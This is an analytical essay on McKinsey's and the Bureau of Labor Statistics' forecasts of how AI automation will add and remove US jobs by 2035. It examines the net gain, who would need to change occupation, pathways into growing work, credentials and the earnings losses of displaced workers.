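Rising living standards are a less certain source of new jobs. As people get richer, they spend more on services such as restaurants, travel and childcare, and many of these services still need workers. If household incomes rise by 20 percent over the decade, and families spend 1.2 percent more on childcare for each 1 percent of extra income, they would buy 24 percent more childcare. Because one adult can't safely watch many more toddlers than today, childcare centers would need about 24 percent more staff.

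Florida, the urbanist who compared the coming shift to the decline of farming, expects much of this growth in what he calls wellness. He told Gioino that displaced service workers could move into fitness, dermatology or Pilates studios, and that some old service jobs would turn into much better-paid ones.

The extra income has to reach people who will spend it on such things. Much of that income would come from automation itself, which links the 41 million new jobs to the 36 million. A company that saves $10 million in wages can cut its prices, pay its remaining staff more or keep the money as profit. Lower prices and higher pay leave many households with more to spend. Profits go mostly to richer people, who save a larger share of their income. A clerk who has taken a lower-paid job will probably spend less on extras such as Pilates.

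### Builders, electricians and data centers

The physical and tech economies overlap because AI needs buildings, cables and power stations as well as programmers. Ramírez and colleagues attribute the demand for workers in both to the AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure. Gioino reports that private investment in AI reached nearly $345 billion worldwide in 2025, citing Stanford AI Index figures from McKinsey's November follow-up.

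The Bureau also projects that AI will make several industries grow quickly, but most of them are small. Employment in solar power generation would rise by 153 percent, and wind and geothermal power would also be among the ten fastest-growing industries. These three and a fourth, smaller branch of power generation would together add only about 35,800 jobs. Companies that run data centers and related services would add 120,400, and makers of electrical equipment such as batteries and fiber optic cable would add 45,500.

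The larger gains are in broader industries. Construction would gain 410,700 jobs, and professional, scientific and technical services 926,700. The Bureau expects demand for AI systems, research and consulting to drive growth in the second sector, but that sector also includes architects, vets and accountants. Even if AI were responsible for all of these jobs, it would account for about 1.3 million, well below the 2.2 million in health care.

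### The net gain of five million

The net gain of about five million jobs isn't very precise because it is a small difference between two large, rounded numbers. If the unrounded numbers were 36.4 and 40.6 million, the gain would be only about four million.

According to Gioino's report on McKinsey's November follow-up, total work hours would grow at different rates for workers of different racial groups, based on the jobs they hold today. Averaging these rates, weighted by each group's share of the workforce, gives a national growth rate that can be used to check the forecast.

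| Group | Approximate share of workforce | Projected growth in hours, 2025–35 | Contribution to total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 3.4% | 2.0 points |
| Latino | 19% | 1.4% | 0.3 points |
| Black | 12% | 2.1% | 0.3 points |
| Asian | 7% | 5.8% | 0.4 points |

The Latino share of the workforce follows from Gioino's figures, since Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packers' jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce. The other shares are round numbers. The total comes to about 3 percent, or 5.1 million of today's 170 million jobs. The agreement shows that the 36 million and 41 million figures are consistent with the follow-up, but it isn't independent evidence, because the follow-up builds on the September report.

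Ramírez and colleagues also expect fewer workers to fill these jobs. The economist Dean Baker notes that the youngest baby boomers will turn 70 by 2034, when very few of their generation will still be working. He adds that the foreign-born workforce will grow far less than in the past decade, and that the share of women aged 25 to 54 who work or look for work has barely risen in 25 years.

McKinsey's claim is stronger than that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected the labor force to grow more slowly from 2024 to 2034, not to shrink. The bureau also warns against treating the gap between its employment and labor force projections as a labor shortage, because the first counts jobs and the second counts people. An aide who works for two agencies counts as two jobs but one person.

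If McKinsey is right about the number of workers, employers won't be able to fill all the jobs they want to. Some jobs would stay vacant, and others would pay more. Higher pay would make it worthwhile to automate tasks such as washing dishes, which had been cheaper to leave to people. The five million is an increase in labor demand, so employment could grow by less or even fall.

### A better-paid mix of work

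The jobs gained would be better paid than the jobs lost. Ramírez and colleagues project that roughly 60 percent of growing employment would be in the top two wage quintiles, mostly in health care, construction and management. More than 70 percent of declining employment would be in the bottom two, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transportation. If growth and decline were spread evenly across the pay scale, both figures would be 40 percent.

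These percentages probably apply only to occupations with a net gain or loss of jobs, and so to far fewer than 41 million jobs. If the 11 million transitioning workers equal the total loss in shrinking occupations, growing occupations must gain 16 million jobs for the country to gain five million overall. The other 25 million new jobs would replace jobs lost in the same occupations. On these assumptions, the top two quintiles would gain about 9.6 million jobs in growing occupations. The bottom two would gain at most 6.4 million and lose at least 7.7 million, so the country would have fewer low-paid jobs than today.

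Not all the growth is in good jobs, though. Catlin writes that 92 percent of healthcare support jobs, such as home health aide, are in the bottom two quintiles. The Bureau expects this occupational group to grow fastest. The quintiles appear to rank jobs by current pay. A shortage of aides could raise their wages, but public budgets limit how much many agencies can pay.

### Comparison with the federal projections

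The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The gain of 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent, is slightly larger than McKinsey's but much smaller than the 10.9 percent growth of the previous decade. The bureau projected a gain of 5.2 million in its preceding edition, described in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026).

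For most occupational groups the two forecasts also point the same way.

| Occupational group | McKinsey, to 2035 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | Grows | +13.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | Grows | +8.0% |
| Management | Grows | +6.2% |
| Construction and extraction | Grows | +5.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | Shrinks | +4.3% |
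| Sales | Shrinks | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | Shrinks most | −4.0% |

The Bureau and McKinsey disagree about transportation. The Bureau expects online shopping to eliminate jobs in stores and replace some of them with jobs at warehouses and delivery companies. McKinsey presumably expects a similar number of parcels, but its model also includes robots and self-driving vehicles. Which forecast is closer will depend mostly on how soon trucks and vans can complete their routes without a driver, and whether someone still has to carry parcels to the door.

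Retirements could absorb a 4 percent decline in office work over ten years. In McKinsey's forecast, automation alone would remove far more than 4 percent of the demand for office workers, though general growth would restore part of it.

This gap comes from how the Bureau treats AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. It adjusts its projections for AI conservatively, and only where it finds convincing evidence. Most of the adjustments concern computing, media and design, business administration, and law. In its slides, the Bureau expects employment to fall in several business and office occupations and expects a mixed effect on computer occupations.

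The assumption of steady progress has worked well for the Bureau, partly because employers take time to adopt new technology. It fits this decade less well because AI has improved much faster in the past few years than most earlier technologies did. The Bureau partly acknowledges this when it writes that future progress could be faster than in the past. Its projections usefully show what the economy would look like if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, but the actual shift between occupations will probably be larger.

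The similar totals are weaker support for McKinsey than they look. The Bureau first projects the labor force and the overall economy, then uses those projections to derive employment by industry, and then by occupation. It does not try to anticipate business cycles. With this method, AI can move jobs between industries, but mass unemployment caused by AI would hardly show up in the total. McKinsey may have used similar population and growth figures for its 41 million. If so, both organizations would arrive at about five million whether or not growth replaces the work that automation removes.

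Alongside its projections, the Bureau now sorts occupations into four categories by their exposure to AI, from low to very high. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations are in the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives. Adding these up as jobs at risk would be a mistake. The Bureau states in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that the categories don't forecast growth or decline, or distinguish whether AI would automate work or help people do it. The categories are also relative, so some occupations would rank highest even if AI could do very little. Three of the five sources used to create them assess AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

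Gad Levanon compared two of these exposure measures with recent federal employment data and found that higher exposure on one was associated with slightly faster job growth. The same data show clerical and sales jobs falling sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. These trends match the direction of both forecasts, but for office work they are more consistent with McKinsey's large decline than with the Bureau's 4 percent decline.

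### Jobs that nobody has imagined yet

Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to create new occupations because earlier general-purpose technologies did. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues, compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles and found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were doing jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1940. For example, the index added mental-health counselors in 1970 and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

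If workers had moved into new titles at a constant rate over those 78 years, about 1.2 percent of employment would have shifted each year, or 11 percent in a decade. At that rate, 19 million people in 2035 would have jobs with titles that do not exist today. In a 2017 report, McKinsey gave a lower estimate based on past trends. It expected 8 to 9 percent of labor demand in 2030 to be in new types of occupation, which works out at about 11 million people over ten years.

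Neither number can simply count toward the 41 million, because a new job title isn't necessarily an additional job. Some people who now repair wind turbines would otherwise have been electricians. Cybersecurity analyst is a fairly new title, but a forecast of computer jobs already includes it. Adding new titles to a forecast for existing occupations would therefore count some jobs twice.

New occupations also take a long time to become large. The Bureau projects that wind power generation will add 8,300 jobs, a rise of 62 percent, which means the industry employs only about 13,000 people today, decades after the first commercial wind farms. An occupation that AI creates in 2031 may have only a few thousand workers by 2035.

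Autor and colleagues also found that new job titles appear mainly where technology augments what workers produce or where customers want more of it, and that automation did not have the same effect. Since 1980, automation has reduced demand for labor more than it did before, while the boost from augmentation has not grown to match. McKinsey's prediction of new work therefore depends on its assumption that employers will augment more hours than they displace.

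AI also differs from the technologies in this record because it may be able to learn, within months, the new kinds of desk work it creates. The spread of power looms created work for mechanics because the looms could not learn to repair themselves. With AI, a new occupation would last only if it required manual work, a human presence or someone to take responsibility, or if people preferred to deal with a person. There will probably be such occupations, since customers already pay extra for live music and handmade furniture, but the history of job titles is a poor guide to how many people they will employ.

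### How long the building boom lasts

Building a data center takes many more people than running it. Construction employment therefore depends on how much companies are currently building rather than on how much they have already built. Suppose they build 100 data centers a year, and each takes 1,000 builders one year and then employs 100 permanent staff. In the first year there are 100,000 builders. After ten years at the same pace there are still 100,000 builders, plus 100,000 permanent staff. If construction then stops, only the permanent staff remain.

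McKinsey counts jobs added from today, when the AI construction boom is already well under way. Building at the present pace until 2035 would keep today's builders employed, so AI will add construction jobs only if companies are building more in 2035 than they are now.

They might be. Servers wear out or become obsolete within several years, and newer ones often need more power and cooling, so old data centers need refitting. The Bureau expects electricity demand to keep rising through 2035, largely because of AI. Much of the other work, such as repairing bridges from the 1960s, has nothing to do with AI.

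But construction is also one of the least stable parts of the economy. After the housing boom ended, US construction employment fell by more than two million between 2006 and 2011. AI companies could stop building data centers because they run out of money or customers, or because better chips and software let them do much more with the ones they have.

A construction collapse on the scale of 2006 would reduce the net gain but would not cancel it by itself. The Bureau's growth figures imply that construction now employs about 8.2 million people, so the industry would have to grow by 60 percent to supply five million jobs on its own. New occupations could more easily account for the net gain, because five million jobs would be only 3 percent of employment in 2035. If the base case includes that many, the whole net gain depends on occupations that nobody can yet describe.

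The table applies some round numbers to the base case, in millions of jobs.

| Illustrative case | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 41 | 36 | +5 |
| Construction adds 2 million fewer | 39 | 36 | +3 |
| New occupations add 5 million fewer | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Both shortfalls | 34 | 36 | −2 |
| Both shortfalls, and automation removes a fifth fewer jobs | 34 | 29 | +5 |

The last row matters because the same events can affect both how many jobs are created and how many are removed. If companies stop building data centers because AI has disappointed them, they will probably also automate less, and the jobs saved could make up for the jobs that never appear. If they stop because they can run far more AI on the hardware they already own, automation would become cheaper just as data center construction ended. Both shortfalls could then coincide with the loss of more than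 36 million jobs.

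## Who are the 11 million workers who may need a new occupation?

In McKinsey's forecast, automation would remove 36 million jobs, but growth would replace most of them with new jobs in the same occupations. The 11 million are workers in occupations where growth would replace too few of the lost jobs. Ramírez and colleagues do not give the calculation in their summary, but a small example shows how it probably works.

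The table describes an imaginary town of 170 workers, each representing a million Americans. The totals are McKinsey's, but the three occupations and the split between them are invented.

| Occupation | Jobs removed by automation | Jobs added by growth | Net change | Workers who need a new occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | 9 | −11 | 11 |
| Nurses | 8 | 18 | +10 | 0 |
| Electricians | 8 | 14 | +6 | 0 |
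| Total | 36 | 41 | +5 | 11 |

Software does the work of eight nurses, but the town's older residents need 18 more nurses, so no nurse has to leave nursing. Clerks lose 20 jobs and gain only nine. They are the only workers who need a new occupation, although automation has removed jobs in all three occupations.

The number of workers who seem to need a new occupation depends on how finely the town divides its occupations. If it counted clerks and nurses together as hospital staff, that group would lose 28 jobs and gain 27, so only one worker would seem to need a new occupation.

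This kind of count also treats the country as a single labor market. A billing job lost in Ohio and another gained in Texas cancel out, even if the clerk in Ohio can't move. The 11 million therefore leaves out people who can stay in their occupation only by changing employers or moving. Part-time work could also raise the number, because a store that needs 40 fewer hours a week may cut two 20-hour jobs.

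### Why the range is so wide

The range of 6 to 16 million, or about 4 to 10 percent of current employees, reflects different assumptions about the pace of automation and its effect on labor demand. In the town, if automation removed a quarter more jobs in every occupation, the clerks would lose 25 jobs and still gain nine, so 16 would need a new occupation. If it removed a quarter fewer, six would.

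The example matches McKinsey's range exactly because of the invented numbers. But a real forecast would also be sensitive to the number of jobs removed, because growth offsets only part of the loss in a shrinking occupation. In this example, a 25 percent change in the jobs removed changes the number of clerks who have to leave by 45 percent.

At the high end, the town would also run short of jobs. Automation would remove 45 jobs and growth would add 41, leaving 12 openings in nursing and electrical work for 16 clerks. McKinsey's claim that the challenge is "mobility, not scarcity" may therefore be wrong near the top of its range, unless faster automation also raises incomes and demand.

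As Ramírez and colleagues describe it, the range doesn't account for slower growth. Medicaid cuts or a halt in data center construction could raise the number above 11 million even if automation went exactly as McKinsey expects.

### Retirement and ordinary turnover

Some of the 11 million may never have to look for a new occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes between workers who transfer to another occupation and those who leave the labor force, often to retire. In a declining occupation, employers don't need to replace everyone who leaves.

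It isn't clear whether McKinsey subtracts these retirements. Its definition of a transitioning worker covers only people who move to another occupation. But in 2023 McKinsey calculated past occupational shifts from net changes in employment, which look the same whether a clerk retrained or retired. If the 2026 model uses the same method, the 11 million includes some people who will retire rather than change occupations.

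The number of workers who need a new occupation depends on how quickly jobs disappear. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, 2.5 percent of them retire each year, and employers will need 300,000 fewer by 2035. If the decline is spread over ten years, about 224,000 people retire and 76,000 have to leave for other reasons. If it happens within three years, about 73,000 retire and 227,000 have to leave for other reasons. McKinsey's forecast seems to put the fastest adoption in the early 2030s, so retirements would account for less of the decline than a ten-year total suggests.

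The aging population should help somewhat. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects more people to leave the labor market through 2040 and fewer to enter it. Its projection assumes net immigration of 410,000 people a year, in line with the reduced level of 2025.

Far more people change occupation in normal times than the forecast would require. In a survey for McKinsey's *The upskilling imperative*, 34 percent of employed respondents in the third quarter of 2024 had switched jobs since March 2020, and half of those had changed occupation. If the survey is representative, about 27 million people changed occupation in four and a half years, or six million a year, compared with 1.1 million a year for the forecast's 11 million.

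The two numbers measure different things, however. The survey relies on people's own idea of an occupation and would include a student who stops waiting tables to become an engineer. Most such moves also cancel out, since one person becomes a waiter as another stops. (Official figures have limits too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that its samples are too small to measure past moves reliably in many occupations, so it estimates the likelihood of a move from characteristics such as age and education.)

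Even so, turnover on this scale lets an occupation shrink without many dismissals. If a 22-year-old who would have become a billing clerk trains as a dental hygienist, a water company can leave a vacant position unfilled rather than dismissing a clerk. Young people would then bear much of the harm, because they would find fewer starting jobs. The 11 million is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many established workers would be forced out of their occupations, unless the decline is sudden or larger than McKinsey expects.

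### Changing occupation and changing field

The figure of 770,000 workers a year in Estrada's newsletter includes only those who would move to a different occupational group, about 70 percent of all the workers who may need a new occupation.

| Moves | Average per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All transitioning workers | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| To a different occupational group | 770,000 | 7.7 million |
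| Within the same group | 330,000 | 3.3 million |

Catlin writes that the forecast of 770,000 people changing fields each year is 3.6 times the historical rate, which implies that about 214,000 a year used to do so. Gioino reports an average of 788,000 a year between 2019 and 2022. Under the forecast, people would therefore change fields at almost the pandemic rate for ten years.

Federal occupational groups are only a rough guide to how big a job change is. A mail carrier who becomes a court clerk stays in the office and administrative support group, while a shipping clerk who starts filling orders in the same warehouse moves to the transportation and material moving group.

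The forecast looks less unusual when compared with all changes of occupation. In its 2023 report, McKinsey counted 8.6 million occupational shifts from 2019 through 2022, 50 percent more than in the previous three-year period. That is about 2.9 million a year during the pandemic and 1.9 million before it, both well above the forecast's 1.1 million a year.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the periods. If restaurants cut 100,000 jobs in one three-year period and restore them in the next, both periods show a shift, but a six-year comparison shows none. A ten-year forecast that leaves out recessions will therefore show fewer shifts than a series of short counts. McKinsey may also have changed its method since 2023. The forecast seems to involve an unusual number of people leaving their field, but not necessarily an unusual number changing occupation.

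### Pay, sex, education and age

Much of the shrinking work in office support, retail and transportation is poorly paid. Gioino reports that lower-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to have to change occupation.

With an overall rate of 7 percent, about 12 percent of lower-wage workers would need a new occupation, compared with 1.6 percent of higher-wage workers. This assumes that "lower-wage" means the bottom two wage quintiles, "higher-wage" means the top two, and the middle quintile's rate is halfway between theirs. The bottom two quintiles would then account for about 71 percent of the 11 million. This fits McKinsey's statement that they contain more than 70 percent of declining employment, so the assumed definitions are probably close.

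In the 2023 edition, workers in the two lowest pay quintiles were up to 10 and 14 times more likely to need a new occupation than the highest earners. That comparison used only the top quintile, so the lower ratio in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that automation has shifted toward higher-paid jobs.

The pay gap depends on McKinsey's assumption that AI will mostly augment managers, lawyers and other professionals. If employers used AI to replace more of these workers' hours, the gap would narrow and the 11 million total would probably rise. AI has improved quickly at professional work done on a computer, so the forecast is more likely to understate than overstate the risk to well-paid workers.

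The 2023 edition also found that women were 1.5 times more likely than men to need a new occupation, because so many women worked in office support and customer service. Office support still faces the largest losses in the 2026 forecast. But in 2023 McKinsey expected transportation jobs to grow by 9 percent by 2030, and it now expects them to decline. Most transportation workers are men, so the gap between the sexes has probably narrowed.

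People with less education are also more at risk. McKinsey found in 2023 that they held a disproportionate share of jobs in the two lowest wage quintiles, and it expected declines mainly in work that doesn't usually require a college degree.

Age matters partly because of retirement. A 63-year-old clerk may be able to stop working, and a 23-year-old has spent little time in the occupation. A 48-year-old may have two decades of experience that employers in another field won't pay for, and nearly as many years left to work.

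### Race and place

The November study by the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility applies the forecast to different groups of workers. According to Gioino, automation would take over a similar share of each group's hours, but employers would displace a larger share of those automated hours for some groups than for others. The displaced share is 41 percent for Latino workers, 40 percent for Black workers, 37 percent for White workers and 36 percent for Asian workers.

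The study attributes the gap to the jobs people hold. Black and Latino workers spend more of their time on standardized, easily checked tasks where mistakes matter little. They also do more physical work, which makes up 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers.

The first reason explains the gap better than the second. Pinder, the McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement differs little between physical and cognitive work. If he is right, doing more physical work wouldn't by itself raise a group's displaced share, but that share would depend more on how soon robots become cheap and capable.

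The differences of three or four percentage points between White workers and Black or Latino workers become larger when the study counts people, with Black and Latino workers about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation. As with the town's clerks, a slightly larger loss of hours can push many more people out of an occupation if its growth is also weak. If Asian workers face the same risk as White workers, the 20 percent gap means that nearly 8 percent of Black and Latino workers would need a new occupation, compared with about 6.6 percent of the others. Differences by race are therefore much smaller than differences by pay.

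Black workers are overrepresented in all six occupations with the steepest projected declines. They hold 37 percent of mail sorting and processing jobs, about three times their share of the workforce, according to EconoTimes.

For rural workers, the study focuses mainly on physical work, which takes up 34 percent of their hours, compared with 28 percent for urban workers. Rural workers also hold 28 percent of the jobs delivering mail and washing dishes. As with race, the share of hours automated could be similar in urban and rural areas while the effects differ. The effects on rural workers may also come later, because robots will probably spread more slowly than software.

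The national count probably understates the difficulty for rural workers. A city clerk who loses a billing job may find another across town, but a rural county may have only one hospital and one post office. If the new job in the same occupation is 200 miles away, a rural worker may have to change occupation even though the model counts the loss as offset.

The study's projections are also limited because they are based on the jobs each group holds today, so a Black cashier and a White cashier would face the same projected loss of demand. Discrimination in layoffs or hiring could widen the actual gap, and movement into growing occupations before 2035 could narrow it.

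### Did the pandemic moves do no lasting damage?

According to the September report, as described by Gioino, the 788,000 moves a year between 2019 and 2022 took place "without lasting damage." Those moves differed in several ways from the ones in the forecast, which makes them a less reassuring precedent.

Many people who left their jobs during the pandemic chose to. McKinsey reported in 2023 that about 48 million Americans quit in 2021 and 51 million in 2022, and some found better-paid work. Employers were so short of staff that they hired and trained people without the usual experience. About ten million jobs were still vacant in April 2023. The federal government had also sent households stimulus checks and temporarily raised unemployment benefits, which gave some workers more time to look for a job.

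A waiter who left for a warehouse in 2021 could usually go back, because restaurants were still hiring. McKinsey found that openings for lower-wage work had not declined and that fewer people were willing to take them. By contrast, a mail sorter who loses their job to a machine in 2032 may not find the same work elsewhere, because other post offices may have bought the same machine.

The data are also too coarse to show that nobody suffered lasting harm. McKinsey inferred moves between occupations from 2019 to 2022 using net changes in employment, and acknowledged that it could not trace individuals. Occupations paying more than $57,000 a year added about 3.5 million jobs, but McKinsey could not tell how many went to people who had moved up rather than to new entrants. In April 2023, labor force participation was still 0.7 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, equivalent to about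 1.9 million people. Some had retired or stopped working for other reasons, and participation had been falling for 20 years, so the gap doesn't prove that changing occupation hurt them. But total employment could recover fully even if some people who lost their jobs never found comparable ones.

The pandemic surge was also shorter. Catlin writes that it lasted a year or two, while this one would last at least a decade. Three years at the pandemic rate comes to about 2.4 million moves between fields, less than a third of the 7.7 million in the forecast. Gioino reports that workers change employers less often than they did around 2000, so they would also start out less mobile.

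The pandemic showed that American workers can change fields in these numbers for a few years when employers badly need staff. An aging workforce could cause staff shortages again in the 2030s, especially in health care. But a shortage of nurses would help a displaced mail sorter only if they could qualify as a nurse, and McKinsey expects almost half of workers to face an unpaved pathway.

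## How hard would it be to move from shrinking to growing jobs?

McKinsey expects about 1.5 million of the 11 million transitioning workers, or one in seven, to have a direct pathway into a growing occupation. The other 9.5 million would have to retrain for longer, accept lower pay or earn a credential first, and some would have to do all three.

### How McKinsey grades a pathway

Each grade depends on demand in the new occupation, skill overlap, pay and the time needed to get legally required credentials. Ramírez and colleagues describe the three grades in words. In *The jobs number is the easy part*, Neely (2026) adds limits on training time. Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, took these limits second-hand from the newsletter State of AI.

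| Grade | Description | Training time, according to Neely | Share of transitioning workers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Limited retraining and no loss of income | Under six months | 14% | 1.5 million |
| Winding | More new skills, or a pay cut | Up to two years | 41% | 4.5 million |
| Unpaved | Large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials | Presumably over two years, or blocked in another way | 45% | 5 million |

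The shares match the "one in seven" and "almost half" that Ramírez and colleagues give for direct and unpaved pathways, leaving 41 percent for the rest. These figures presumably describe each worker's best option, since almost any worker would also have a poor one.

The cutoffs matter a good deal. The pathway from billing clerk to medical secretary can be direct if the required course takes five months, but it becomes winding if the local college stretches the same course to seven.

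Ramírez and colleagues write that every transitioning worker has a route into growing work, but there may not be enough openings for everyone who has the same route. Suppose hospitals need 50,000 more medical secretaries, and 200,000 billing clerks and 100,000 bank tellers could each learn the job in a few months. All 300,000 have a direct route, but at most one in six can get one of these jobs. The forecast has enough openings in total for everyone, so the rest would have to make a harder move.

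Low-paid workers have the fewest good options. Gioino reports that about 10 percent of transitioning workers who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. The gap is a little surprising because the pay condition should favor low-paid workers. Most growing jobs pay more than a dishwasher earns, whereas a well-paid manager can easily lose income by moving. The gap must therefore come from skills and credentials. A manager who changes fields usually has a degree, as well as budgeting and supervisory experience that many employers want.

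Low-paid workers are also far more likely to have to move. Using the rates estimated earlier, about 12 percent of lower-wage workers would need a new occupation, compared with 1.6 percent of higher-wage workers. If the wage brackets roughly match, about 11 percent of lower-wage workers would need to move but have no direct pathway, compared with 1 percent of higher-wage workers.

### Three moves

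Catlin works through three examples from the research. In each one, a different barrier does most to stop the worker.

| Move | Skill overlap | Pay | Credential | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | About 58% | Substantial gain | Many employers want a degree and a certification | Credentials that no law requires |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | About 20% | Little room to rise | About a month of instruction | Skill gap, and little reward for closing it |
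| Packager to fabrication worker | About 52% | Meaningful gain | None | Practice on machines |

An administrative assistant already plans, schedules, coordinates, documents decisions and deals with the people a project affects. The assistant would still have to learn forecasting, quality management, process improvement, business development and formal methods of scheduling. Catlin considers this gap manageable. The larger obstacle is the bachelor's degree and professional certification that many job postings ask for. Earning them can cost thousands of dollars and take several years, so an assistant may be able to do the job long before getting an interview.

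The 58 percent also has a weakness that Catlin doesn't discuss. Software is taking over tasks such as scheduling meetings and recording decisions from assistants, and it can do them for project managers too. By 2035, the skills that carry over may be worth less to an employer than the ones the assistant lacks.

Many assistants will be looking for other work. According to *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue, except among medical secretaries and assistants, for whom it projects 4 percent growth by 2034. For many assistants, a job in a hospital's front office is more realistic than one in project management, although the raise would be smaller.

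The dishwasher has only a fifth of the skills that a home health aide needs and would have to learn how to assist patients and check their vital signs, but the required instruction takes about a month. The assistant has 58 percent of the skills needed for their move but may need years to qualify. Skill overlap is therefore a poor guide to how long a move takes.

The month of training is probably not the only thing keeping more dishwashers from becoming aides. Many employers prefer a nursing assistant credential, which takes longer, and nearly all healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two wage quintiles. A dishwasher would give up a month's pay to move to another poorly paid job, one that involves lifting patients and driving between their homes. Raising aides' wages would help more here than improving their training.

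A packager who moves into fabrication, which means making and assembling parts, can already lift, check quality and operate equipment such as forklifts. The skills they lack include mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor work and the use of particular machines. They can't practice these at home because the factory owns the machines, so they need an employer willing to train a beginner. A company could make this move possible by itself more easily than the others. The move also depends on fabrication jobs growing, which Catlin expects but cheaper robots could prevent.

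### Credentials

About 85 percent of growing jobs call for a credential. Estrada and Catlin both report that the law requires one for 38 percent and employers prefer one for another 47 percent. Because these shares add up to 85, they must be percentages of all growing jobs.

| Of every 100 growing jobs | |
|---|---|
| The law requires a credential | 38 |
| Employers prefer one, but the law does not require it | 47 |
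| No credential | 15 |

Of the 85 jobs, 47 (55 percent) require a credential only because employers want one. Catlin writes that this hiring convention accounts for nearly half of the credential problem, but by these figures it accounts for more than half.

According to R Street's *Middle-Skills Workforce Development* (2026), the share of the US labor force that needs a license to work rose from 5 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2020. The figure for growing jobs is higher, at 38 percent, probably because so much of the growth is in health care. Nursing licenses protect patients, so a government could not simply abolish them to help displaced workers.

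Employers could drop their own preferences for credentials at any time, but they have reasons for them. A manager with 300 applications can cut them to 80 in a few minutes by requiring a degree, even if the degree has little to do with the work. AI now lets any applicant produce a polished letter and résumé, so some employers may rely on credentials more. A shortage of workers would make this harder, because a company that insists on a degree may have nobody to hire when only four people apply.

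McKinsey's definition leaves it unclear whether the grades count credentials that employers prefer but the law doesn't require. Ramírez and colleagues list time to acquire "legally required credentials" among the four conditions, and treat other credentials as barriers that can worsen or block a pathway. If the grades count only the legal requirements, the assistant's move to project management looks much easier than it is, and fewer than 14 percent of workers would have a direct pathway in practice. If the grades also count employers' preferences, a change in hiring habits could turn many winding and unpaved pathways into direct ones without anyone learning a new skill.

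Workers report the same obstacle. In McKinsey's survey for *The upskilling imperative*, about 45 percent of employed people who were open to a new job and willing to change occupation said their top barrier was needing different experience, skills, credentials or education. Among those who wanted a new job but would not change occupation, 28 percent said the same.

### Place and lost wages

The four conditions leave out where the new job is. Gioino reports that about 76 percent of growing jobs can't be done remotely, including jobs in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* that about 73 percent of Americans live and work in the same county.

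The 76 percent is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of these jobs are wherever people live. Every county has old people who need care and roofs that need repair. Remote jobs may be harder to get, because they are open to applicants from the whole country. Distance is a bigger problem for workers whose best pathway leads to a specialized employer. A packager in a town without a factory can't become a fabrication worker there, and a clerk with a mortgage and a parent to look after can't easily move 300 miles to work at a data center.

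Training also costs wages. Catlin points out that a worker with a child or small savings can sensibly turn down a pathway that would pay off over ten years, because it begins with months without pay. A simple formula gives the time needed to recover the cost:

years to break even = (wages lost during training + fees) ÷ annual raise

Suppose a worker who earns $36,000 a year stops work for a six-month course that costs $3,000. The worker gives up $18,000 in wages, so the total cost is $21,000. If the new job pays $42,000, the $6,000 raise covers that cost in three and a half years. If it pays $38,000, recovering the cost takes ten and a half years. A 30-year-old might retrain for the $42,000 job, but a 60-year-old would probably lose money by retraining for the $38,000 one.

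By Neely's cutoff, a course just under six months could still count as part of a direct pathway. "No loss of income" therefore seems to mean that the new job pays at least as much as the old one. It doesn't mean that the worker gets through the move without losing money. (The cost is lower for someone who has already lost a job and can't find another, since that person gives up fewer wages by studying. But someone in that position often has less money to live on in the meantime.)

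### What happened to workers who lost their jobs

Economists have followed displaced workers for decades and found worse outcomes than a pathway grade would suggest. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records from 1974 to 1986 to compare people who left firms during mass layoffs with similar people who kept their jobs. Everyone in the comparison had been with their employer for at least six years. The displaced workers' earnings started to slip before they left, dropped sharply when they did, and recovered only partly. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of annual earnings, and were large even for people who found jobs at similar firms.

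Pennsylvania lost much of its heavy industry in those years, so it was a very bad time to lose a job there. Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to cover the whole country over a longer period in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). They added up the earnings that men with at least three years at their employer lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. Men laid off when the national unemployment rate was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years of previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. For a worker who had earned $40,000 a year, those losses would be $56,000 and $112,000.

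Changing occupation explains part of the fall in earnings after a job loss. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022), Huckfeldt found that the losses fell mainly on people who ended up in lower-skilled occupations. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Braxton and Taska used online job postings to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed, and compared this with displaced workers' later earnings. They found that technological change accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in earnings. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use their old ones.

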